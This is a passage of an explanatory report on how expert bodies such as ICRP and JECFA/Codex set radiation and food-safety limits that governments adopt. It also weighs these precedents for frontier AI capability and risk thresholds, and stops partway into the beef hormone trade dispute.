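# Expert bodies that set limits governments adopt, and what they show for AI

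## What it means to let experts draw the line

Governments often leave small groups of specialists to decide where a legal limit falls. They have done so for radiation, pesticide residues in food, air pollution, the export of weapons-related technology and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One of the oldest of these limits applies to people who work with radiation. In the European Union a radiographer or a nuclear plant technician may normally receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year from the job. (The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, adjusted for the biological damage that different kinds of radiation do. Natural sources give most people two or three a year.)

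The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), rather than any parliament, worked out the limit on workers' radiation doses. A congress of radiologists founded the commission in 1928. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) describes it as an advisory body and a registered charity. Twelve members and a chairman approve its recommendations, and about a hundred scientists do the work under them. *Dose limits*, a page in ICRPaedia, an online reference to the commission's work, gives the recommended limit for workers as 20 millisieverts a year averaged over five years, with no single year above 50. The limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert a year.

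ICRP cannot inspect a hospital or fine a power company, so its dose limit has force only if a government adopts it. In Europe, the treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community already called for "maximum permissible doses compatible with adequate safety" and left the doses themselves to later legislation. According to the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013), a group of scientific experts advised that European standards should take account of ICRP's 2007 recommendations, and the Council kept the existing limits but dropped the routine five-year averaging. Article 9 therefore sets a limit of 20 millisieverts for any single year, though a national authority may allow up to 50 in special circumstances if the five-year average stays within 20. Member states had to write this into their own law and may set stricter limits.

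ICRP claims that virtually all national radiation rules rest on its recommendations. That claim fits Europe well and the United States less well. US federal regulations (eCFR, *Occupational dose limits for adults*) set the yearly limit at 5 rems (50 millisieverts), two and a half times the European limit. A government can base its rules on ICRP's system without adopting the limit ICRP recommends.

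These terms apply equally to food, exports and air. The dose limit is a **line**, meaning a numeric limit, list entry or prohibition that separates what people may do from what the law restricts. ICRP is an **expert body**, a group that recommends or fixes lines and whose members are chosen for technical knowledge, not elected. An **adopter** is the government, agency or treaty body that turns an expert body's line into law. **Transposition** is copying an outside line into national or regional law. This happened twice before the dose limit reached a French or Polish hospital, first from ICRP into the directive and then from the directive into the national code.

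Delegation of this kind can go wrong in several ways. **Capture** occurs when those a body regulates, or a political patron, steer its decisions. For example, a minister could replace an air-quality panel's independent scientists with loyalists, or an industry could fill the panel with its own consultants. **Deadlock** occurs when a body cannot decide because its rules let opponents block action. The usual cause is a **consensus rule**, under which one member's objection blocks the decision. A government can also ignore its experts, or shrink the body until its advice no longer matters.

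### Estimating a harm and accepting it

Setting a limit involves two jobs, which calling the limit "scientific" obscures. **Risk assessment** is estimating how much harm an exposure causes. **Risk management** is deciding how much of that harm to accept and what to do about the rest. The distinction is widely used largely because of the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report Congress ordered after disputes over saccharin, nitrites in food, asbestos and formaldehyde insulation had cast doubt on federal decisions. The committee divided risk assessment into four steps, listed in the National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment*: identify the hazard, work out how harm varies with dose, estimate how much exposure people get, and combine these into a statement of the risk.

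ICRP assumes that harm from radiation rises in proportion to dose, even at low doses, and estimates the combined harm from cancer and heritable disease at around 5 per cent per sievert (1,000 millisieverts). This implies that a year of exposure at the European limit adds a risk of about one in a thousand, and a year at the American limit about one in 400. These are averages for a notional reference person, not predictions for any one worker. These estimates are risk assessment. Deciding whether one in a thousand is a fair risk to ask workers to take for their wages is risk management, and more epidemiology would not settle it. ICRP also recommends a limit, so governments that adopt it accept ICRP's judgement about what is tolerable along with its science.

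The estimate of harm and the policy on how much harm to tolerate can also change separately. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, proposed to drop a 50-year-old requirement that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below the legal limit. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 had attacked the principle as a flawed reading of radiation risk. WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reported that the commission kept its model in which risk rises in proportion to dose, and WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reported that the dose limits would stay too. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the old rule to a 55-mile-an-hour road on which drivers must also go as slowly as is reasonable. Edwin Lyman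 of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, answered that the rule gave companies a reason to stay well under the limit.

The 1983 committee thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganisation would not supply. It therefore recommended no radical reorganisation, such as moving the scientists who assess risks and the officials who manage them into separate organisations.

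### Five grades of authority

Expert bodies differ in how much their word binds the adopter. Five grades cover most of the range.

The weakest arrangement is plain advice, which a government may follow or reject without giving a reason. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on biology research that others could misuse, works this way. Formally, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) also only gives advice.

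The next arrangement is advice with a **duty to explain**, in which the law requires the adopter to give reasons when it departs from the experts' advice. In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to explain any important difference between an air-quality limit it proposes and the recommendation of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. The adopter still makes the decision, but critics can challenge its written reasons in court.

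An agency can remove a duty to respond to its expert advisers if that duty exists only in its own regulations, but not if Congress wrote it into a statute. A 1957 law established the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Under the commission's regulations, the committee could also recommend a new rule and expect a response within 90 days. In November 2026 the commission published a rule withdrawing that right, following an executive order to cut the committee back to its statutory minimum. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) gives 1 February 2027 as the effective date, unless significant adverse comments arrive by 17 December.

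A **presumptive standard** is a voluntary standard that the law treats as sufficient unless someone shows otherwise. The leading example is the food standards set by the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body. No country has to adopt its limits, but under World Trade Organization rules, a country whose food-safety measures conform to them is presumed to comply with trade law. A country that wants stricter measures has to justify them scientifically, which puts pressure on countries to adopt the Codex limits.

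Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates exports of arms and dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses), agree on a shared **control list** of goods, software and technology whose export needs a licence. Each state promises to copy the list into its own law, but decides individual licences itself. The promise is political, and no court enforces it. All members must agree to any change to the list.

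The strongest grade is a vote that binds all parties without new ratification. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer, a qualified majority of the parties can tighten the phase-out schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds even the states that voted against it. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which states must ratify.

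At the advisory end of the scale, the experts themselves write the recommendations. Higher up, in Codex, Wassenaar and the Montreal Protocol, government delegates decide, and technical specialists work under them or within the delegations. States seem willing to be bound by a limit mainly when they help set it. A body's grade also doesn't predict how widely governments adopt its limits. ICRP is at the bottom of the scale, yet most of the world's radiation law follows its recommendations, while a list backed by formal commitments can go unchanged for as long as one member objects.

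### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to set their own limits. These are commonly **capability thresholds**, stated levels of AI ability at which a developer must adopt stronger safeguards or halt. One example would be the ability to give a novice working help towards acquiring a biological weapon. Developers check for such abilities with model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do.

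A **risk threshold** is a stated probability and size of harm that nobody may exceed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which the likelihood that criminals use a system to do X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Older industries use specific numbers. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

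The difference between capability thresholds and risk thresholds matters because the harm a model does depends not only on its abilities but also on how many people want to misuse it, what means they have and how well society has prepared. Two capability thresholds that look equally strict, one for cyberattacks and one for biology, may therefore allow quite different amounts of risk. Koessler and her co-authors found in mid-2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and seldom how likely that was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be, because malicious users may have no access to the model or society may strengthen its defences. Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds more principled, but they advise against deciding releases by them alone, since estimates of AI risk are unreliable and a company facing a numerical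 ceiling has a motive to produce a low estimate.

They propose using a limit on risk to set a limit on capability. Somebody first states how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how a capability could lead to injury and look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which governs day-to-day decisions. The radiation dose limit has much the same structure. A badge can measure a dose in millisieverts, and the figure of 5 per cent per sievert converts that dose into an amount of harm. AI evaluations measure capability much as the badge measures dose, but there is no agreed rate for converting their results into harm.

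A **compute threshold** is cruder and even less directly tied to harm. The European Union's AI Act sets one by presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Such a threshold is easy to check but is a weak indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

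AI developers mostly set their own capability thresholds. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, with each company choosing its own. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic are among those that have published frameworks. Each company picks the level, usually runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards suffice, though since 2023 a few arrangements have given outsiders a say. In radiation protection, ICRP recommends limits and governments adopt them, but here the regulated company fills both roles. This is why people working on AI policy have looked for precedents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, brought nuclear and aviation representatives to a discussion of thresholds at the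 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records a good deal of doubt about the analogy, because AI systems keep changing, there is little incident data, and a general-purpose system has no fixed list of ways to fail. Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

### Why anyone accepts the line

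A limit that nobody accepts is hard to enforce. Political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf, distinguish two reasons people accept limits. **Input legitimacy** is acceptance based on who takes part in a decision, as when residents put up with a by-law they dislike because they elected the council. **Output legitimacy** is acceptance based on good results. Most airline passengers don't know who certifies aircraft, but they board because aircraft seldom crash.

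Expert bodies start with little input legitimacy because no electorate chose them. ICRP has tried to make up for some of this by putting drafts of its 2007 recommendations out for public consultation in 2004 and 2006, and it said it expected wider acceptance as a result. It also has a claim to output legitimacy, because its estimate of cancer risk changed little between 1990 and 2007, so governments that had based laws on the older figure did not have to replace them.

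A developer's own threshold is weak because the public had no part in setting it and the field is too young to have decades of avoided disasters as evidence. Participants in Paris observed that any threshold reflects a value judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that stating it as a probability can hide that judgement. Koessler and colleagues, who approach the question from the technical side, encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now but name regulators as the most legitimate actors to define them.

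## Radiation dose limits since 1928: the International Commission on Radiological Protection

ICRP began by advising doctors and only later wrote limits for whole populations. In the 1920s doctors who worked with X-rays and radium were losing fingers to skin cancer and dying of blood diseases. In 1928 the second International Congress of Radiology, meeting in Stockholm, created the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee to advise them. The committee recommended lead screens of stated thickness, a working day of at most seven hours and a month's holiday a year, but set no dose limit. According to ICRP's *History*, it took its present name in 1950, when it reorganised to cover radiation outside medicine.

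### A private charity that picks its own members

No treaty created ICRP and no government appoints its members. Open Charities' *The International Commission on Radiological Protection*, a copy of the British charity register, lists it as a charitable incorporated organisation, registered in that form on 31 March 2016, with an office in Ottawa. Its Main Commission has thirteen members, who approve ICRP's recommendations and serve four-year terms, according to Cousins (2015), who chaired it at the time. Specialist committees and temporary task groups draft the reports. According to ICRP's *Annual Report 2024*, its members come from more than 40 countries, and the commission invites them as unpaid, independent experts.

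The sitting commission elects its successors. For most of its history, it chose them from candidates that it or the national delegations to the radiology congress had nominated. ICRP announced five new members of the Main Commission for the 2025–2029 term, from Britain, Japan, Spain and the United States.

Between 2016 and 2020, ICRP received 79 per cent of its regular income from voluntary contributions and 21 per cent from sales of its publications. The donors include governments, nuclear and other industries, international agencies and foundations, so many of them have a stake in where the limits are set. ICRP publishes its finances and accepts donations on the understanding that donors may not influence its work programme or choice of members, but no outside body enforces that understanding.

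### From a tolerance dose to a calculated risk

In 1934 the committee recommended its first numerical limit, 0.2 röntgen (an old unit of X-ray exposure) a day. That is roughly 500 millisieverts a year, 25 times today's limit. Specialists called this a **tolerance dose** because they believed the body could repair damage below some threshold. The evidence was thin. Physicists had measured exposures in well-run X-ray departments, seen that the staff looked healthy, and set the figure at a small fraction of the dose that reddens skin.

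Geneticists undermined the idea of a tolerance dose. Hermann Muller had shown that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, apparently in proportion to dose, and by the 1950s reports of excess leukaemia among American radiologists and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had raised the worry that no dose might be safe from cancer risk either. Nuclear weapons and reactors would also expose far more people to some radiation. In 1950 ICRP lowered its limit to about 150 millisieverts a year. By 1958 it had settled on an average of 50 millisieverts a year over a career, with a formula allowing a worker aged N a lifetime total of 5 × (N − 18) rems (one rem is 10 millisieverts). A 40-year-old could have accumulated 110 rems, or 1.1 sieverts.

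In Publication 26 (1977), ICRP tried for the first time to derive the worker limit from an explicit estimate of risk. It put the chance of a fatal cancer at about 1 per cent per sievert and compared the risk to radiation workers with that in industries that people regarded as safe, where fewer than one worker in 10,000 died in an accident each year. ICRP expected the average radiation worker to receive about 5 millisieverts a year, a tenth of the limit, which kept the annual risk within that range at one in 20,000. A worker who received the full 50 millisieverts every year would face an annual risk of one in 2,000, well above it.

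ICRP kept the annual limit at 50 millisieverts and dropped the age formula. David Sowby, its scientific secretary, had written in an October 1974 letter that the new method produced exactly the limit the commission had used for two decades. The match doesn't show that anyone chose the method to get that result, but comparing against different industries, or basing the test on the most exposed worker, would have produced a different number.

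### The linear model and ALARA

The risk calculation depended on the **linear no-threshold model** (LNT), ICRP's assumption that harm rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. LNT applies to **stochastic effects**, mainly cancer, where the dose changes the probability of harm but not its severity. Burns and other **tissue reactions** occur only above a threshold dose, so a limit set below that threshold can prevent them.

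Studies of the atomic bomb survivors support a linear relationship between dose and cancer risk down to about 100 millisieverts. Below that, the background rate of cancer hides any effect. About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2026 proposal. If 10,000 workers each received 10 millisieverts, the linear model would predict about four extra cases, using ICRP's current estimate for workers of 4.2 per cent per sievert. About 2,000 of the workers would die of solid cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily move that total by 40 in either direction.

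Very large studies can reduce the uncertainty about low doses. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study, both still running, have so far found a linear association between dose and some cancers even at low doses. Estimating how steeply the risk rises with dose still involves judgement. To estimate the risk to workers, ICRP halves the risk it derives from the survivors' high, sudden doses, because it judges that the same dose does less harm when spread over years. ICRP warned in 1977 that the true risk at low doses might be below what its deliberately cautious assumption implied.

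If every dose carries some risk, doses below the limit can still cause harm, so ICRP adds two requirements. Any use of radiation should do more good than harm (**justification**), and operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the limit, taking costs and social factors into account (**optimisation**). American regulators call the second requirement **ALARA**. ICRP's 1959 wording was "as low as practicable", which it changed to "reasonably achievable" in the 1970s.

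Judging whether a dose reduction is "reasonably" achievable requires a price. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the NRC offers $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. A shield that spares ten workers a tenth of a rem each saves one person-rem, so by this figure an employer should buy it at $4,000 and may decline it at $20,000. At a serious cancer risk of 4.2 per cent per sievert, $5,200 per person-rem is about $12 million for each serious cancer avoided.

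### What 20 millisieverts a year amounts to

Between 1977 and 1990, ICRP raised its estimate of the risk of fatal cancer among workers from about 1 per cent per sievert to about 4 per cent. Many commission members had thought the existing limits adequate, perhaps even too strict. Then researchers, some of them at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, recalculated the doses at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and found that the older figures were wrong. The survivors were also ageing, and more of them were developing solid tumours, which can take decades to appear.

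In Publication 60, which it adopted in 1990, ICRP lowered the worker limit to today's five-year average of 20 millisieverts a year. It wanted to keep a working lifetime's dose from exceeding about 1 sievert:

20 millisieverts × 50 years = 1,000 millisieverts = 1 sievert

1 sievert × 4.2 per cent per sievert = 4.2 per cent

The 4.2 per cent comes from ICRP's Publication 103 (2007), which kept the 1990 limits. ICRP's estimate for workers had been 5.6 per cent in 1990 and fell mainly because geneticists had lowered their estimate of inherited disease. The figure measures detriment, which combines the chance of fatal cancer with allowances for non-fatal cancer, heritable disease and years of life lost. Roughly, a worker who received the maximum dose every year from 18 to 68, which almost nobody does, would face a one in 24 chance of serious harm from the job.

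Choosing a limit of 20 millisieverts a year was a matter of risk management. In 1990 ICRP's members considered the lifetime risk from a range of annual doses and judged where continued exposure became unacceptable for a worker in normal conditions. A limit of 10 millisieverts would have halved the detriment to 2.1 per cent, and one of 50 would have raised it to 10.5 per cent. Hospital managers, unions and reactor owners might have chosen a different limit.

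ICRP also chose how far to cut the limit in 1990. The estimated risk per sievert had roughly quadrupled since 1977, but ICRP cut the average limit by a factor of only two and a half. A year at the old limit carried a risk of about 0.05 per cent on the 1977 estimate, while a year at the new limit carried about 0.08 per cent on the 1990 estimate. ICRP therefore accepted a somewhat higher risk at the limit, even though it had lowered the permitted dose.

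### One limit on its way into law

In 2011, ICRP cut its recommended limit for the lens of the eye because of new evidence of harm. Radiation can cloud the lens and cause cataracts, a particular worry for cardiologists who work beside an X-ray beam. ICRP had long recommended a limit for workers of 150 millisieverts a year, but studies of bomb survivors, Chernobyl clean-up workers and medical staff had found clouding at lower doses than the old threshold implied. At a meeting in Seoul that April, ICRP issued a statement that put the threshold at 0.5 gray (500 millisieverts for X-rays) and lowered the limit to 20 millisieverts a year, the same as for the whole body. A worker exposed at that limit every year would reach the threshold in 25 years.

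European law sets a procedure for such changes. Article 31 of the Euratom treaty requires the European Commission to consult a group of scientific experts, mostly public health specialists from the member states, before it proposes radiation standards. The proposal then goes to the Economic and Social Committee and the European Parliament for opinions, and the Council, made up of national ministers, decides. The expert group had already backed ICRP's 2007 recommendations. The Commission made its proposal in September 2011, five months after the Seoul meeting, and the Council adopted Directive 2013/59 on 5 December 2013.

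The ministers wrote in the directive's preamble that it should follow ICRP's new guidance on the lens of the eye. Article 9 limits the dose to 20 millisieverts a year, though a state may instead allow 100 over five consecutive years, with no more than 50 in any one year. Member states had until 6 February 2018 to write this into their own law. Britain, then a member, did so in regulations that took effect on 1 January 2018. France issued a decree in June 2018 and let employers use the five-year version until mid-2023. Italy issued its decree in July 2020, more than two years late.

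The dose limit was adopted unchanged, but France took twelve years to apply it fully. No elected body chose the figure. Parliament could only give an opinion, and ministers accepted a judgement that thirteen people had reached in Seoul.

In the United States the limit for the lens is still 15 rems (150 millisieverts) a year. In 2016 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an advisory body chartered by Congress, recommended cutting it to 5 rems. The NRC replied in its 2026 proposal that the findings were preliminary and that the existing annual limit was already less than half of ICRP's new threshold. That comparison is weak because ICRP treats the threshold as a cumulative dose, which a worker at the American limit would pass in under four years.

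### The critics

Some of ICRP's harshest critics had helped to build it. Karl Morgan, a physicist who ran radiation protection at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory in Tennessee, led the commission's work on radioactive material inside the body. He came to believe that too many members owed their careers to nuclear establishments and would not recommend limits that hurt their employers. He also objected that ICRP's 1977 system allowed larger doses to single organs than before. By then, his colleagues had voted him off the Main Commission and given him emeritus status.

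The overlap that Morgan complained of was real. Cousins lists Henri Jammet, a senior physician at France's Atomic Energy Commission, as chair of two ICRP committees in turn. But in the early decades, nuclear agencies employed many of the people who understood radiation, and a commission without them would have known much less. The membership lists can't show whether their employment biased the dose limits.

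Alice Stewart, a British epidemiologist, disputed the risk estimates drawn from atomic-bomb survivors. In the 1950s she had found that children whose mothers had abdominal X-rays during pregnancy were more likely to die of cancer. In 1977 she, Thomas Mancuso and George Kneale reported that workers at Hanford, the American plutonium plant, had a higher cancer risk than the survivor studies implied. She argued that the people who lived through the blast, burns and infections of 1945 must have been unusually hardy, so any estimate based on them would be too low for ordinary workers.

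Other epidemiologists criticized the Hanford study's statistics. ICRP and the scientific committees it relied on kept the atomic bomb survivors as their main source, because no other group of that size included both sexes, all ages and such a wide range of doses. Newer worker studies give some support to Stewart's view that ordinary occupational doses carry a measurable risk, but they haven't confirmed the size of the effect she reported from Hanford.

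The critics were closer than ICRP to being right about the direction of the error. From 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two Livermore scientists, pressed for a tenfold cut in the American limit for the public. In 1979 Edward Radford, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on radiation risk, sent ICRP's chairman a scathing letter about the commission's 1977 recommendations. The commission held its position for another decade and moved once the data on atomic bomb survivors had changed. Britain's official advisory board moved sooner, telling employers in 1987 to keep workers' average dose to 15 millisieverts a year.

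ICRP has since opened up its procedures. It consults the public on drafts, and in 2018 it published an account of its ethics based on four values: doing good and avoiding harm, prudence, justice and dignity. In its annual report for 2025, ICRP (2026) gives priority to a full revision of its system, for which it is consulting outside experts and interested groups. These changes address the complaint about secrecy better than the complaint about self-selection. The commission still decides what to do with outside comments and who will sit on the next commission.

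None of this did much to slow adoption abroad. *International Commission on Radiological Protection* (Lindell, Dunster and Valentin, 1999) described the body's history and policies for a Chinese journal of radiological health, whose editors recommended the article as a guide to China's new safety standards. ICRP had no power over China, but it offered a complete system that specialists in most countries had already learned. Political scientists call such a network of like-minded experts an epistemic community.

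### Fifty millisieverts in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its rules in 1991 to follow ICRP's Publication 26, including its use of effective dose, which converts any exposure into the whole-body dose that would carry the same risk. The NRC also adopted the lower limit for the public, 1 millisievert a year, that ICRP had recommended in 1985. But it declined to adopt ICRP's new limit of 20 millisieverts a year for workers, citing its own regulatory experience, and kept its limit of 5 rems (50 millisieverts).

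The NRC had justified its annual limit of 5 rems by arguing that a radiation worker's risk of fatal cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. Under the ICRP's 1990 estimate, that argument no longer held up well for workers exposed at the limit, because each year of exposure gave them about a one in 500 risk of fatal cancer.

In December 2008 the NRC's staff recommended that the agency align its rules with Publication 103. In 2012 the commissioners approved work on updated methods of calculating dose but refused to prepare a lower limit. When the staff asked for public views in 2014, they received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters, most of them opposed, largely because the writers doubted that the safety benefits justified the cost. The agency dropped the project in December 2016 and concluded that its existing rules gave adequate protection.

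The NRC also faced pressure to loosen its rules. In February 2015 three petitioners asked it to abandon the linear model and raise the worker limit to 10 rems, partly on the theory that small doses of radiation are good for people. The agency rejected the petitions in 2021 because no authoritative national or international scientific body supported that theory as a basis for regulation. The NRC had declined to adopt ICRP's limit, but it relied on the views of ICRP and similar bodies to defend its own.

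### The 2026 proposal to drop ALARA

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 instructed the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, which it said "lack sound scientific basis". The order also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, under which an employer who kept doses below a fixed number would have to do little more to reduce them. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors and laboratories, had dropped ALARA by January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

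The NRC announced its proposal on 1 July 2026. It had examined determinate limits and concluded that the evidence didn't support them for cancer, because nobody has established a dose below which the risk disappears. It cited a 2020 analysis which found that a threshold, if one existed, would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the annual worker limit. An executive order had required the agency to look for an alternative to the linear model, but it found none with enough scientific agreement and kept the model.

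The NRC had more freedom over how much effort employers must make below the limit. It proposed to delete ALARA and replace it with a "graded approach", in which particular doses trigger particular duties. In its examples, an employer would train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem in a year and monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem. Employers could also use cost calculations to show that further protection was unreasonable. The NRC argues that ALARA had become a demand to keep reducing doses with no stopping point, and that companies often spend well above the NRC's own benchmark on these reductions. It also says the new approach still meets the international requirement for optimisation.

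The main limits would stay the same, but some permitted doses would rise. A worker could receive up to 10 rems (100 millisieverts) in one year, twice the annual limit, if the five-year average stayed below 5 rems. The threshold for radioactive releases from a site would rise from 10 to 25 millirems a year. By the agency's figures, this would raise the risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 4 to 9 per 10,000 people exposed.

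Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told The Daily Record (*US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, 2026) that the proposed rule change would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, told KIRO 7 (*As Trump boosts nuclear power*) that companies would not let doses rise to the limits. There is some reason to believe this, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. But this also suggests that companies have less to gain from the change than its supporters claim.

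The specialists Nuclear News interviewed had mixed views. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, agreed that people had consistently misread ALARA, but he called the expected savings, about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, "quite small". The savings could vanish if workers saw the job as riskier and asked for higher pay. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University, a new member of ICRP's Main Commission, liked the graded approach in principle but thought 0.5 rem was too high a trigger for individual monitoring. She also objected that the NRC would extend the annual limit without setting a lifetime one. ICRP derived its own annual limit from a lifetime total of about 1 sievert, whereas a worker who averaged 5 rems a year for 50 years would accumulate 2.5 sieverts.

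The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 15 July, and comments closed on 31 August, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). In July the NRC expected to finish the rule within months. In November it published other final rules under the same executive order, including one, described in the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), that shortens contested licensing hearings. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final radiation rule since then, so ALARA remains a legal requirement for its licensees.

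## Food safety limits since 1956: JECFA, Codex Alimentarius and the force of trade law

ICRP both estimates the harm radiation does and recommends how much of it to accept. In food safety, two bodies divide those jobs. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) is a panel of scientists that two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), have convened since 1956. It works out how much of an additive, a contaminant or a veterinary drug residue people can safely eat. The member governments of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the same agencies set up in 1963, decide which limits to adopt.

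A limit on a veterinary drug usually begins when a government wants one. A Codex committee of government delegates puts the drug on a priority list. JECFA then reviews the safety studies and recommends a maximum residue limit, the most that may remain in meat or milk. Governments comment on the draft before it reaches the full Codex commission, which tries for consensus. If that fails, the commission can adopt the limit by a simple majority of the votes cast, so one objector cannot block it.

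JECFA's members serve as individuals and take no instructions from their governments. Codex delegates represent their governments and may consider matters that toxicologists do not, such as whether farmers need a drug.

### One acceptable daily intake, from rats to diet drinks

JECFA states most of its conclusions as an **acceptable daily intake** (ADI), the amount of a substance, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that a person can consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. JECFA's 1981 ADI for the sweetener aspartame shows how the calculation works.

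Toxicologists fed rats aspartame daily for most of their lives and compared them with rats that had none. JECFA judged that 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day did the animals no harm. For a person weighing 70 kilograms, that would be 280 grams of pure sweetener a day. JECFA then divided by a safety factor of 100, made up of a factor of 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats and another 10 in case some people are more sensitive than others:

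4,000 mg/kg ÷ (10 × 10) = 40 mg/kg

40 mg/kg × 70 kg = 2,800 mg a day

A can of diet drink contains roughly 200 to 300 milligrams of aspartame, so a 70-kilogram adult would have to drink 9 to 14 cans a day to reach the limit.

JECFA set its aspartame limit by dividing 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a dose taken from rat studies, by a safety factor of 100. The factor is a convention that two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed in 1954 as a reasonable margin. No experiment could show that 100 is right and 50 or 200 wrong. The FDA itself allows 50 milligrams of aspartame per kilogram a day, a quarter more than JECFA. In choosing the factor, scientists decide how cautious to be, even in a system that separates them from governments.

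On 14 July 2023 two groups connected with WHO published findings on aspartame that many readers thought contradictory. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified the sweetener as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", its Group 2B. JECFA reaffirmed the limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram in the same joint release (IARC, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released*, 2023).

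Ireland's food regulator, the FSAI, explained in *Aspartame* (2023) that IARC assessed the strength of the evidence that aspartame could cause cancer, while JECFA assessed the risk from its use in food. IARC's groups don't rank substances by how much cancer they cause. IARC puts processed meat in the same top group as tobacco smoke because the evidence that each causes cancer is strong, although smoking kills far more people.

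The evidence against aspartame was weak and came mainly from studies that linked artificially sweetened drinks to liver cancer. Leprêtre, who writes on food regulation for an American law firm, noted IARC's caveat that bias or confounding could explain the link. People often switch to diet drinks because they are overweight or diabetic, and both conditions raise the risk of liver cancer. JECFA also considered the cancer studies. Moez Sanaa, the head of WHO's food standards unit, called the evidence in people "not convincing" and asked for longer studies, in a statement reprinted in Perfumer & Flavorist's *IARC x WHO Release Aspartame Hazard and Risk Assessment Results*. A substance can therefore be a possible cause of cancer without there being good grounds for lowering the permitted intake. The two findings would conflict only if better studies found extra cancers among people who stay below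 40 milligrams per kilogram.

### How a trade treaty gave Codex limits legal weight

Until 1995 a government that disliked a Codex limit could ignore it at no legal cost. The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened on 1 January of that year, and its members accepted the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), which covers rules that protect human, animal and plant health. Exporting countries had long complained that importers used food safety as a pretext for keeping out foreign goods. The negotiators needed an outside yardstick to tell a genuine health rule from a disguised trade barrier, and for food they chose Codex. Four provisions matter most:

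- Under Article 3.1, members must base their health measures on international standards where these exist.
- Under Article 3.2, the law presumes that a measure which conforms to an international standard is lawful.
- Under Article 3.3, a member may choose stricter protection if it has a scientific justification.
- Under Article 5.1, a member's measures must rest on an assessment of the risks.

Suppose Codex sets limits for a cattle drug in muscle, liver and kidney. A country that copies all three into its law gets the presumption, and an exporting country that sues must overcome it. A country that copies the muscle limit but writes its own for liver has probably based its rule on the standard without conforming to it. It does not get the presumption, but the exporting country must still make its case first. A country that bans the drug must be able to cite a risk assessment that supports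 the ban.

Governments still have to adopt Codex limits into their own rules. Many poorer countries use them where they have no limits of their own, although some constitutions restrict how far a legislature can accept an outside body's standards before they are written.

### The beef hormone case

A dispute over beef tested what these articles meant. American and Canadian farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster on less feed. The European Communities (EC), as the EU was known in trade law, had banned the practice in the 1980s and refused beef from treated animals. Codex had adopted standards for five of the six hormones in dispute, on JECFA's advice that their use was safe if farmers followed good practice. In 1996 the United States and Canada challenged the EC's ban at the WTO.

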